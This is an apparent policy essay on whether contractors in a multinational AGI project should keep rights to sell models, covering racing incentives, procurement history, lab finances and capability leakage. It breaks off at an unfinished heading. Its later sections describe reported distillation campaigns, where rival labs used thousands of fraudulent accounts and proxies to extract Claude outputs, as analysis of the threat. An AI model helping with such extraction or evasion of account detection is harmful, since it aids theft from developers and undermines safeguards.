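Sales rights make it easier for a lab to pass off an unauthorized model as a permitted one. A lab with no licence would have trouble explaining where a frontier model came from. A licensed contractor could claim that its product was the project's model with some permitted fine-tuning, and an inspector would have to work out whether fine-tuning could explain the improvement. This excuse would mostly be unavailable if the project ran the models itself and contractors sold access without holding the weights.

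If verification is weak, the ban could fail even when most labs are honest. Each lab would have to consider that another might be cheating, and a lab that believed it was behind would have a reason to cheat too.

### Who would be left to race at home

How much a ban changes depends on which labs exist alongside the project.

| Labs in the country | Outside frontier training is legal | An enforced ban covers everyone |
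|---|---|---|
| One contractor and no other frontier lab | No domestic rival, though teams inside the lab may compete | Much the same |
| Several contractors | Contractors race with their own models, partly on income from the project's | Contractors compete on products and for the next contract |
| Contractors and uncontracted labs | Everyone races, including labs the project has no contract with | Uncontracted labs sell smaller models, or license the project's |

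A contractor with a monopoly would have no domestic competitor, so sales rights couldn't make it race one. Hadshar and Davidson think a single Western project would probably reduce racing between Western developers, but doubt that the reduction would be large. Teams inside one project could still race each other, but their common employer could tell them to stop, and no team would lose its whole business by coming second.

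Hadshar and Davidson's more important reason for doubt is that governments could also regulate separate labs. One option in the note is to require every developer to get a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model. If governments would do that anyway, merging the labs would help less than a comparison with today's race suggests. They acknowledge that good regulation is hard and might never happen, in which case a single project would help more.

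Competition can also push labs to be more careful. Hadshar and Davidson describe "races to the top" in which labs scrutinise each other's systems, publish safety research to look more responsible than their competitors, and build safer products because customers want them. Customer demand has this effect only if customers can tell which product is safer. It also depends on labs having customers, so a project that refused commercial rights would lose any market pressure towards safety. Nobody knows whether competition over AGI would make labs more or less careful on balance, and Hadshar and Davidson don't try to estimate this.

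Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that centralising Western AI development would be harmful overall, mainly because it would concentrate power, though they call the question very unclear. A monopoly contractor would most reliably remove domestic rivals, but it also looks like the worst case for concentration of power. No competitor would have the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct, and it would have less reason to sell its best systems widely.

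If the project has several contractors, rivalry between them depends largely on whether they build one model together or each build their own. Separate models would let governments compare results and give them a fallback. But if each contractor could later sell the model it had built, the old race would continue inside the project on publicly funded chips. A ban on training outside the project wouldn't prevent this. The project would have to either set one pace for all its teams or let every contractor sell the best model, whichever team had built it.

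Uncontracted labs are a problem whether or not the project allows contractors to sell models. If the project hires one lab and holds it to a slow pace, the others can carry on and take its customers. The project would get only the limited benefit that Gan finds when one lab slows down alone. Refusing the contractor commercial rights would then mostly affect which labs get the customers. Belfield's plan to give the partnership the newest chips first would slow the uncontracted labs, but only gradually, and only while chips stayed scarce.

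### Racing for the next contract

Contractors could still race to sell to the government even if nobody sold anything to the public. The best evidence for this comes from American defence procurement in the 1980s.

Lichtenberg (1986) argues in *Private Investment in R&D to Signal Ability to Perform Government Contracts* that the US government encouraged companies to do military research at their own expense, instead of paying for it, because it often didn't know which company was best. It held "design and technical competitions", in which three or four firms typically submitted proposals of tens of thousands of pages and the highest score usually won. A good proposal took research, and able firms could produce one more cheaply than weak firms, so a company that spent its own money on a proposal gave evidence of its ability. If the government had paid the whole cost, a proposal would have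 revealed much less.

These competitions seem to have attracted a lot of private money. Lichtenberg uses data on individual firms' research spending, sales and federal contracts to estimate that about 30 percent of private industrial R&D in the United States in 1984 was related to government procurement, mostly for defence, and that rising federal demand accounted for almost half of the growth in private R&D between 1979 and 1984. Both figures depend on a statistical model. Two cruder methods that Lichtenberg reports put the share of private R&D aimed at federal missions at very roughly 10 to 15 percent. Even at that lower share, firms were doing a lot of research that no contract had directly ordered.

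A joint AI project that chose its contractors based on their latest models would create the same incentive, because each lab would want the best private model on the day of the decision. The first two premises would then hold in a slightly different form even without commercial sales, since labs would continue their research outside the project and pay for it from the next contract they hoped to win. The project could weaken the incentive by judging labs on their work inside the project, which it would have watched for years. That would favour existing contractors over newcomers, but give them less reason to run a frontier program on the side.

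The profits on offer in defence were large as well. Rogerson (1989), in *Profit Regulation of Defense Contractors and Prizes for Innovation*, argues that defence procurement rules reward innovation by letting the winner earn more on production contracts than it needs to cover its costs, including its cost of capital. Rogerson used stock-market data to estimate this extra profit on twelve major aerospace projects and found it was large. On this view, the system needs the extra profit, so a government can't simply negotiate it away.

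Earlier work by Rogerson, which Lichtenberg summarises, gives the reason. A government can't easily observe how hard a contractor is working or how well a project has gone. If it pays the same fee whatever happens, the contractor makes the most money by doing as little as possible. If it pays more for success, the contractor works harder but also has a reason to exaggerate its results. For a joint AI project, a flat fee would remove much of the reason to race and some of the reason to do good work. A reward for capability would bring the race back and tempt labs to understate dangers that might delay the next stage.

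The comparison with aircraft is imperfect because an aircraft maker earns its reward over years of production, while a lab can copy a finished model almost for free. A lab's equivalent of a production run would be a contract to run the model for millions of government users, or to train its successor. In awarding those contracts, the project could give weight to safety work or to accurate reports of failures, but it can't make commercial customers do the same.

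More recent evidence suggests that government contracts and private customers motivate research about equally. *Innovation for hire* (2020) finds that contractors spend more on R&D when they sell more to the federal government, but that their R&D spending per dollar of sales is indistinguishable between federal and private business. The study is descriptive and doesn't measure speed. Still, if AI labs behaved the same way, replacing a lab's commercial sales with government contracts of the same value probably wouldn't reduce its research much, so the joint project would have to control what that research was for.

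### Rivals abroad

A domestic ban doesn't bind foreign labs. China wouldn't be a founding member under MacAskill's plan, and a joint project that had stopped the race among its own labs could still be racing the Chinese government.

Hadshar and Davidson think the size of the lead matters most here. Only a country far ahead can slow down at the dangerous moment without being overtaken. Pooling all Western chips in one project would speed it up and might extend its lead, so faster development early on could mean less racing later. That seems right but incomplete, and they give several ways it could go wrong. China might centralise too, perhaps more efficiently. A single project might be more bureaucratic and less inventive. China might try to slow the project down, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. And if governments had justified the project as a way to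 beat China, they would find it harder to pause even with a large lead. Hadshar and Davidson can't say whether the overall effect would be more racing or less, but they tentatively guess that racing with China would intensify.

Sales rights play only a small part in this. The governments would set the pace, and their fear of China wouldn't depend on whether contractors could sell models. The rights could still affect the politics, because contractors that earned more from each new model would have a reason to argue for a faster pace, and the foreign threat would be their best argument.

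*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a prediction, addresses the foreign race directly and keeps the labs separate. In it, the United States and China regulate AI together and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author contributed some of the scenario's text, existing companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek would still train models and use them for business. They would work in monitored data centres under a ceiling on capabilities, which both countries would raise at the same time and rate.

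Plan A therefore keeps private frontier research and the sales that fund it, and prevents racing mostly by making it illegal to exceed the ceiling. A lab that could have reached the next level a year early would have to wait for everyone else, so being early would be worth much less. Labs would have more reason to lobby for a higher ceiling, which is a slower kind of race that regulators could at least see.

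The plan also reduces the reward for being first. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* rejects nationalisation and defends "total research transparency", which would require companies to make their research public. The scenario's team expects this to let more companies reach the frontier and to cut AI companies' profits dramatically. Krier objects that the plan would weaken property rights and commercial incentives, and that a ceiling is a poor way to spread AI through the economy. Lower profits are part of how the plan would reduce racing, so the disagreement is about how much useful innovation would be lost as well.

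To guard against cheating, the plan would have both governments control the supply of new chips and track down old ones. The team estimates that they could find 98.5 percent of the old chips. Astral Codex Ten reports the team's calculation that a country would need more than a decade to train a dangerous AI on the hidden 1.5 percent. Gan's equations give a similar figure, 15 years, for a lab that has 1.5 percent of its compute hidden and can't add to it, although the two calculations use different starting points.

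Better algorithms could shorten that time. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that researchers might well publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make limits on data centres useless. Others replied that most algorithmic progress takes a lot of compute and that the plan tries to slow such progress anyway. Krier, citing Epoch AI, also thinks that algorithms have become less important relative to compute. The more algorithms matter, the more publishing every lab's methods would narrow the gap between companies, but the more it would also help anyone training in secret on hidden chips.

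## Would labs, researchers and investors join without the right to sell?

Refusing labs commercial rights can ease racing only if they still agree to work for the joint project. A defender of those rights would argue that governments can't easily order the leading companies to take part, and can't match what customers and shareholders pay them. That argument applies much more strongly to a lab's existing shareholders than to its researchers.

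### What would it cost to replace a year of sales?

The cost of replacing a lab's sales is easiest to estimate for Anthropic, which had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of $17 billion between July and September, up from $1.4 billion in the same months of 2025. Operating expenses slightly exceeded revenue, at $17.5 billion. Replacing those sales for a year at the same rate would cost a government $68 billion.

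Federal agencies spend far less than that on AI. According to Brookings' *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*, they had legally committed $7.2 billion to AI contracts in 2026, so replacing Anthropic's sales alone would cost more than nine times as much. The contracts could eventually be worth up to $91.8 billion, nearly all of it from the Defense Department, but agencies may never spend that much. The Pentagon's 2025 award to Anthropic had a ceiling of $200 million, which is about what Anthropic sells in 26 hours at its current rate.

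The $68 billion overstates the bill in one respect, since a lab with no customers wouldn't need chips to serve them. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic took in about $16 billion and, by Gan and Downing's figures, spent at most $2.4 billion on compute for paying customers. If the same proportion still holds, the government would have to replace about $58 billion. But sales rose 47 percent from the second quarter to the third, and at that rate the next four quarters would bring in about $195 billion. Growth that fast probably won't last. It had already slowed from 144 percent the quarter before, and Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced the third quarter's increase by about $600 million.

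Taxpayers would face this bill only if nobody could sell the models. If the project itself sold access, as in MacAskill's draft, it would receive much of the customers' money and could use it to pay its contractors. A contractor that could still sell models it had trained with its own money would also lose less, at least until those models fell well behind the project's. So the claim that governments can't afford to replace the lost sales revenue is mainly an argument against keeping the models off the market altogether.

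### Who would put up the capital?

Developers must pay for training before they have anything to sell, and here the labs have a bigger advantage over governments. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, which equals 13 years of sales at the current rate. That total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in expected compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

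Investors have been willing to fund AI companies' expansion in advance, but they would be unlikely to do so for a company that couldn't profit from the results. Oreskovic (2026) reports in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* that Anthropic's share sale was to raise about $79.4 billion for the company. Seven strategic partners, including Google and Nvidia, agreed to buy another $26 billion of non-voting stock. The public offering alone came to eleven times what federal agencies had obligated for AI that year. Even before the offering, by Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. Most of this money is for an expansion that hasn't happened yet.

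MacAskill puts the cost of the largest training run by 2030 at $1 trillion. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) argue that middle-sized economies could build frontier models together. They project that in 2028 the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the leading computing cluster $20.6 billion. If each kept growing at the same rate as before, the run would cost about $37 billion in 2030 and the cluster about $75 billion. A trillion dollars therefore looks too high for a single run. Given Anthropic's commitments, it looks about right as a guess at what a leading lab's data centres cost over several years, and a joint project would need data centres too.

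In MacAskill's draft, the United States holds 52 percent of the equity, so its share of a trillion dollars would be $520 billion. The US government spends roughly $7 trillion a year and could find that much if it considered the project urgent enough. But Congress would have to keep approving the money, probably for years, and a contractor planning its data centres around the project would have to take the risk that Congress would stop.

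A joint project could also raise private capital without giving any contractor commercial rights. Investors want a claim on profits, and they may not care much which organisation makes the sale. MacAskill's draft already allows corporate investors without votes, and Google and Nvidia have just accepted non-voting shares in Anthropic. A project that sold access to its models and shared the profits could probably raise a good deal of money this way.

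People who already own shares in a lab are harder to satisfy. At the offering price, Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion, or 22 times a year's sales. Its shareholders have paid mostly for future sales, and a government that replaced one year's revenue wouldn't compensate them for the rest. Even a 5 percent return on $1.5 trillion would require $75 billion a year in profit, and the company currently makes a small operating loss.

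However, those shareholders have little say in the decision. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters and is held by a company belonging to the seven cofounders. A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic elects a majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. The board would therefore have some legal room to accept a contract that earned less if it thought the joint project was safer. A lab with an ordinary charter would have less room. In Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so the employees might have to approve of the project as well as work for it.

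### Would the researchers come?

Pay at the leading labs is now far beyond any civil-service scale. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, reports that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion, or about $44 million each. The largest stakes raise that average. If the total includes the cofounders, whose stakes are worth about $19.9 billion each, everyone else averages about $17.5 million. At least 400 early hires have $100 million or more, and without them the average for the remaining 4,900 or so would be under $11 million. Even that is a lot of money to risk on a change of employer, or on a change in what the employer may sell.

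Annual pay is a more manageable problem. *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026) puts the cost at more than $100,000 per person per month, or about $6.4 billion a year for the whole staff. That presumably includes stock, because advertised base salaries for senior software engineers are only $350,000 to $850,000 a year, according to *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore). Even if a joint project paid the entire $6.4 billion in cash, it would spend less than a tenth of the cost of replacing the company's sales.

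Under a contract, the government wouldn't have to fit researchers into its own pay scales, because the lab would continue to employ them and pay them partly in shares. A ban on selling the best models would affect them mainly by making those shares worth less.

People join labs for reasons other than equity. Frontier research needs enormous amounts of compute, and a project that ran the world's largest training runs would offer researchers more of it than any competitor. If governments also banned frontier training outside the project, it would be the only legal place to do the work. Neither attraction depends on who sells the models. The project's mission might also appeal to researchers more than a company's if they thought a public project would be more careful.

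Abecassis and colleagues think that good salaries, ample computing power and important questions would be enough for a multinational project to "call home" leading researchers. They note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or currently work in a country other than the United States and China. But a French researcher who has spent twenty years in California would count among the 87, so the figure is better evidence of where researchers have ties than of where they would agree to move.

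The same memo gives a reason to hire whole labs. According to the memo, Meta had plenty of compute and data but struggled to reach the frontier, partly because it lacked a critical mass of leading researchers. If good researchers mostly want to work with other good researchers, a new public institution would find it hard to recruit them one at a time. A contract with an existing lab brings in a team that already works together, an advantage that would last as long as most of the team stayed.

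Even employers find it hard to tell how many of their employees would stay for less money. Fore reports, citing Axios, that Anthropic asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate said they had answered that they wouldn't be happy, and that they wanted to do good while building a lasting business. Dario Amodei is reportedly worried that the financial rewards make it harder to keep people who are committed to the mission.

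There is some evidence on the other side, since at least some of the staff are giving away large sums. All seven cofounders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, and Nolan reports $2 billion in third-quarter charges for a program that matches employees' donations. But people who plan to donate their shares still have a reason to care about the share price, because they will have more to donate if the company wins the market.

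The public listing may give employees less reason to stay for their equity. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their stock on the first trading day, and up to a further 35 percent after the company reports its 2026 earnings. Someone who has already sold $5 million of shares can afford to take a worse-paid job they believe in, but also to retire or start a rival lab. New hires wouldn't have that money, and Anthropic told investors that competition for them was "exceptionally intense", so a project that lasted several years would still have to pay something close to the market rate.

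### What have companies accepted before?

The Energy Department's Genesis Mission is the best current example of companies contributing to public work without immediate payment. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* that eleven companies have committed $2.4 billion to the mission's consortium. The chipmakers Nvidia and AMD promised $1 billion and $500 million, together more than 60 percent of the total. OpenAI promised $200 million, and Anthropic and Google are also contributing.

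The companies are giving tools and compute credits, which generally cost them less to provide than the stated value, and thousands of scientists learn to use their products as a result. Host (2026), in *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions*, describes firms that contribute in the hope of later revenue. An executive at Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, told Host that companies accept an investment and an opportunity cost first, "and then the revenue will flow". The executive also said the arrangement was less about money than about building something together. The government provides some money too, including a $293 million funding call that required large teams to have a private partner.

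The intellectual property terms could also allow commercial use. The executive order that launched the mission in November 2025 required the Energy Department to set policies on who owns, licenses and commercialises the results. It mentions cooperative research agreements as one way to work with companies. Federal law on these agreements generally lets a company get an exclusive licence, within an agreed field, to inventions that a national laboratory's staff make in the joint work.

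Genesis is only weak evidence for commercial rights, because the companies never had to choose between joining and selling their models. They keep their own models and customers, and OpenAI's contribution is small compared with what the leading labs earn in a month. Companies would give up much more by joining a project that owned the frontier model and barred its contractors from selling it.

American research contracts during the Second World War come closer to a test, because the government offered contractors two sets of terms. The economists Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat have studied the contracts of the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which organised much of the wartime research, and the historian Alex Wellerstein the atomic patents. Under the office's usual patent clause, the "long form", the contractor kept title to its inventions and the government got a free licence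 to use them. Atomic work came under the "short form", which let the government decide who would own an invention.

A strict ownership clause evidently did not stop some of the country's most capable companies from taking the atomic contracts. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford for its costs plus a one-dollar fee, and gave up the patent rights. Union Carbide ran one of the uranium enrichment plants at Oak Ridge.

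But the country was at war, and DuPont had its own reasons to refuse a profit, because critics had called it a "merchant of death" for selling munitions in the First World War. It also gave up very little, since there was no market for plutonium in 1942 and it could go on selling nylon and paint. An AI lab that signed over its frontier models would give up its main product. Google is probably the nearest modern equivalent to DuPont, because it has a huge business outside AI models and could survive without the right to sell the project's models.

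### Bostrom's case for leaving the labs as companies

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses these difficulties to argue against joint projects in general. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he proposes that one or more ordinary corporations develop AGI and that people, pension funds and governments around the world buy shares in them. The host government would regulate safety and could block dangerous products. It would also promise not to nationalise the companies or tax them punitively.

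Bostrom's main argument for this model is that it is "incentive-compatible", meaning that the people whose cooperation it needs have their own reasons to adopt it and stick to it. Company leaders, staff and investors keep what they have. Private investors provide most of the capital, so no parliament has to vote for it. The model can use existing corporate law, whereas a treaty could take years to negotiate. Once influential people in many countries own shares, they have a personal reason to oppose anyone who tries to seize the company, including their own government.

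A joint project does worse on nearly all of these points. Bostrom considers a version of MacAskill's plan in which the project contracts work out to companies, as the original Intelsat did. He doubts that this would appeal to existing AI firms, which may find contract work less attractive than "autonomously pursuing their own complete AGI efforts".

The market was already fairly close to Bostrom's model in 2025, and Anthropic's listing has moved it closer. Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that the company set aside up to 20 percent of the offering for retail investors. Those investors share in the profits but have very little control, because the founders hold 50.1 percent. Bostrom would ideally like both profits and control to be spread widely.

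This is a convincing account of what the labs would prefer, but it is an incomplete argument for letting contractors sell project-derived models, because every lab may happily accept an arrangement under which they all keep racing. Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one AGI company or several, and acknowledges that a leading developer has less room to pause when others are close behind.

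Bostrom's single-company version would deal with domestic rivals, for instance by making it illegal to develop AGI without a licence and granting only one. But the model would then lose much of its appeal to incumbents, because the labs that didn't get the licence would have as much reason to resist as under a joint project, unless the winner bought them out at a good price.

The comparison also depends on what a lab could do if it turned the project down. A contract without commercial rights is a poor offer to a lab that can keep training frontier models on its own. If governments had banned outside frontier training, or reserved the newest chips for the project, the same contract might be the best offer available. The labs' preferences would matter most before such a law passed, while they could still lobby against it. Bostrom's promise not to expropriate would rule out the threats that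 make a modest contract look attractive.

Foreign governments might also see the incentives differently from the labs. Bostrom concedes that an American AGI company would pay its taxes mainly to the United States, which gives other countries a reason to prefer an Intelsat-style project, where their share of the profits would not be subject to American tax. Because a joint project needs those governments as well as the labs, it might have to offer the labs less than they would like so that it can offer the other members something.

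### Other ways to pay

A project that refused to grant commercial rights would have to offer something in their place. The rough prices below are for one lab of Anthropic's size.

| What the government pays for | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| The staff, plus a 15 percent fee | $7 billion a year |
| Lost sales, less the compute that served customers | $58 billion a year |
| Lost sales in full | $68 billion a year |
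| A 5 percent return on the offering valuation | $75 billion a year |
| The whole company, with no premium | $1.5 trillion once |

The first row is a cost-plus contract, in which the government covers a contractor's costs and adds a fee. US law caps the fixed fee on such contracts for research at 15 percent of the estimated cost. Like any flat fee, it would give the lab less reason to hurry and less reason to do good work. If the project supplied the chips, the lab's costs would be mostly staff and would total about as much as federal agencies had obligated for all AI work in 2026. The fee would then be under $1 billion a year, which is very little for a company valued at $1.5 trillion. A lab would accept these terms only if it had lost its other options or was lending the project part of its staff.

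Prizes would reward good work, but a prize for the first lab to reach some capability would recreate the race with public funding. A government could instead pay every lab that met a safety standard, so no lab would lose by coming second. The project would need a standard that it could measure and that labs couldn't easily game, and the labs would need enough money to keep going until they met it.

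A buyout would settle the question of commercial rights, because the government would own both the models and the company. Belfield guessed that buying several labs would cost trillions in total. Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI as well as its rocket business, now have a combined offering value of nearly $3.3 trillion. Money might not be enough to buy Anthropic, because the trustees who elect most of its board have no shares to sell. The government would have to persuade them that the project served the company's public purpose.

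A smaller purchase might work better. The governments could pay a lab to give up sales of its most advanced models for two or three years and let it keep everything else. The price would depend heavily on whether its competitors had agreed to the same terms, because a lab that stopped selling alone might never get its customers back. If all the labs stopped together, each would lose the income but keep its market position.

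The cheapest option is to wait for the labs to fail. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders argued in August 2026 that the two companies might never be sustainably profitable, because models lose their value within months, the best ones perform much alike, and competitors give away open models that are nearly as good. They proposed that, if investors came to the same view, the US government should take over the companies and divide them into national laboratories, which would do the research, and regulated utilities, which would run the computers.

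Schneier and Sanders would offer investors and executives no payout and would pay researchers on civil-service terms. Anyone who objected could leave, if the remaining private labs could still afford to pay more. They point to Switzerland, Spain and Singapore, which already operate public AI labs, and to a federal research and development portfolio of $200 billion a year. (That is about what it would cost to replace the current sales of three labs the size of Anthropic.)

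Three months after the essay appeared, investors paid more per share for Anthropic than the company had originally asked, so the markets have not rejected it. The price cuts that Nolan reports fit the essay's claim that models are becoming commodities, but revenue grew by almost half in that quarter. For now, a government that offered civil-service pay and no compensation would be competing with employers who can pay many times as much.

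The essay is still useful here because it implies that the price of a lab's cooperation will move with the market. In a crash, every row of the table would get cheaper, including the first, since researchers would have fewer places to go. A project that had already agreed to give its contractors commercial rights would have bought their cooperation near its highest price. But waiting is also risky, as one of the essay's readers objected, because if the companies fail, somebody will buy their assets, and the buyer might well be another lab trying to reach the frontier first.

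## Would commercial sales pass capabilities to rivals?

Commercial rights would help a joint project recruit labs, but they would also expose its models to rivals, which could be Chinese labs or American labs the project hadn't hired. Those rivals could train on a model's answers, steal its weights, hire the people who built it, or learn from it that a capability is possible. A ban on sales would largely prevent rivals from training on the answers but would do much less to prevent the other leaks.

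### Which leaks depend on sales?

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, so that the student acquires some of the teacher's abilities. The student's developer writes a large number of tasks, collects the teacher's answers and trains the student to produce similar ones. The developer doesn't need the teacher's weights, only a way to send it requests, either with permission or under a false name. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) points out that labs routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. A rival can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts, then use the grades to train the student by trial and error.

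If only member governments used the project's models, outsiders would have few ways to send them requests. Selling access creates the risk of distillation, whoever the seller is. In MacAskill's plan, the project sells API access itself, and a rival could distill from that just as well as from a contractor's product. Having several sellers mainly makes distillation harder to spot. Anthropic says the proxy services that resell Claude to banned users spread their traffic over thousands of accounts, on its own API and on other companies' clouds. If several contractors sold the same model, each might see too little of the traffic to notice a pattern.

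Stolen weights would give a rival the whole model at once. A closed project would face this risk too, and Forethought is unsure whether centralising would make theft less likely, since a single project could afford better security but might provoke stronger and earlier attacks. Sales would add to the risk if they put copies in more places, as Belfield's option of sending the weights to licensees in each country would. A central API would add much less. The security firm CrowdStrike linked Chinese hackers to more than 58 percent of targeted state-sponsored attacks on technology companies (Washington Times, 2026), but that figure counts attacks and doesn't show that anyone has taken a frontier model's weights.

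Researchers who change jobs take methods with them whether or not their employer sells anything. Sales probably add a little to this leak, because product teams have to learn about the model. But a ban on sales could also add to it, if employees left for a competitor because their shares had lost value. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that movement between labs helps both sides, since leading labs also hire from smaller ones.

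The same essay describes "four minute mile" effects, in which one lab's breakthrough shows others that something is possible. Several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, the first such model, and a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a protein-structure model, within seven months of its release. A closed project could keep a breakthrough secret for a while, but probably not for long if nine governments were using the result. A public product would reveal the breakthrough on the first day and give rivals something to test their own versions against.

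### What did the accusers find in 2026?

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. In February 2026 the company accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

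The numbers then grew quickly. In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million Claude responses, according to Ofonagoro (2026), *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. By September, it attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from over 3,500 accounts, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. The two counts may overlap. Anthropic attributed more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot over the same three months.

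Some of that traffic may not have been for training. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports an allegation that Moonshot forwarded its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as its own model's. Over ten days it allegedly relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts. A rival that relays requests this way can use a better model without learning to build one.

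The US government has made similar accusations. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) covers an April White House memo that blamed mostly China-based actors. MeriTalk reports that on September 8 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

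China's embassy in Washington denied the accusations made in the spring and said that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights", according to TechRadar. Outsiders can't easily check either side's claims, because the account records belong to the American companies. Anthropic says that it traced the February campaigns through internet addresses, payment methods and other account data, and that other companies had seen some of the same actors. Anthropic also campaigns for export controls on chips and cites these cases in support.

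The Next Web reports that all the copying campaigns in Anthropic's September report targeted the company's generally available models, and none targeted Mythos, a more restricted one. This supports the idea that copying depends on what is for sale.

### How much does a student model gain?

The clearest measurements come from DeepSeek, which distilled its reasoning model R1 into several sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of models whose weights anyone can download. Epoch AI reports the scores on AIME and MATH, two sets of mathematics problems, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

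| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student scored about nine tenths as high as R1 on AIME, and the smallest scored little more than a third as high. These scores show how close a student can get to its teacher, but not how much of its ability came from distillation, since the Qwen models could already do some mathematics. Epoch AI estimates that distillation let the students reach their GPQA scores with several times less pre-training compute, and their MATH scores with at least a hundred times less.

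Epoch AI doubts that the savings are that large for general ability. It tentatively guesses, from patchy evidence, that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs several-fold but less than tenfold. For comparison, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

Rivals seem able to get enough data to distill a model. Distilling R1 takes about 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have got 100 billion from Claude. But DeepSeek had full access to R1 when distilling it, including the reasoning R1 writes out before each answer. A rival buying answers from a closed model gets less, which is presumably why Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Distilled models also tend to do better on benchmarks than on unfamiliar work, and a lab that wants a model to act reliably over long tasks still has to do much of the trial-and-error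 training itself.

### How far behind are the followers?

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how far open-weight models lag behind proprietary ones. For each open-weight model, Raschka finds the first publicly available proprietary model that had matched or beaten its score on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and counts the days between the two releases. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. By December 3 nobody had released a better open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

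Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects estimates based on Epoch's own tests. Another analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, uses 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with private ones.

| What trails what | Estimate | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model behind proprietary models | Raschka, December 3, 2026 | 93 days |
| Best American open-weight model behind proprietary models | Raschka, December 3, 2026 | 177 days |
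| Open-weight behind closed, average since January 2026 | Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months |
| Open-weight behind closed, cyber abilities | Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Chinese behind American, average since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| Open behind closed, public benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 4 to 6 months |
| Open behind closed, private benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 8 to 10 months |

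The gap looks about twice as long on private questions, perhaps because developers tune their models to the public ones. An estimate of three months is therefore probably somewhat too low. All of these figures also measure the lag from the day a closed model went on sale, and labs may have had equally good models internally well before that.

None of the estimates measures how much of the followers' progress comes from copying. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, before the period the American agencies describe, and it trailed by only 71 days on Raschka's measure. Meta also had plenty of its own compute. So a lab can follow closely without large-scale distillation. Epoch AI thinks the Chinese labs have kept pace mainly because the compute gap hasn't widened much. Anthropic argues that their progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Either explanation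 would produce a fairly steady lag of a few months.

The three agencies make the strongest claim, calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy (quoted in CyberScoop). But counting exchanges can't establish that, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't quantify distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. The evidence seems to support little more than the claim by CrowdStrike cofounder Dmitri Alperovitch, quoted in Just Security, that distillation is "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress.

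### Does leakage speed up a race or slow it down?

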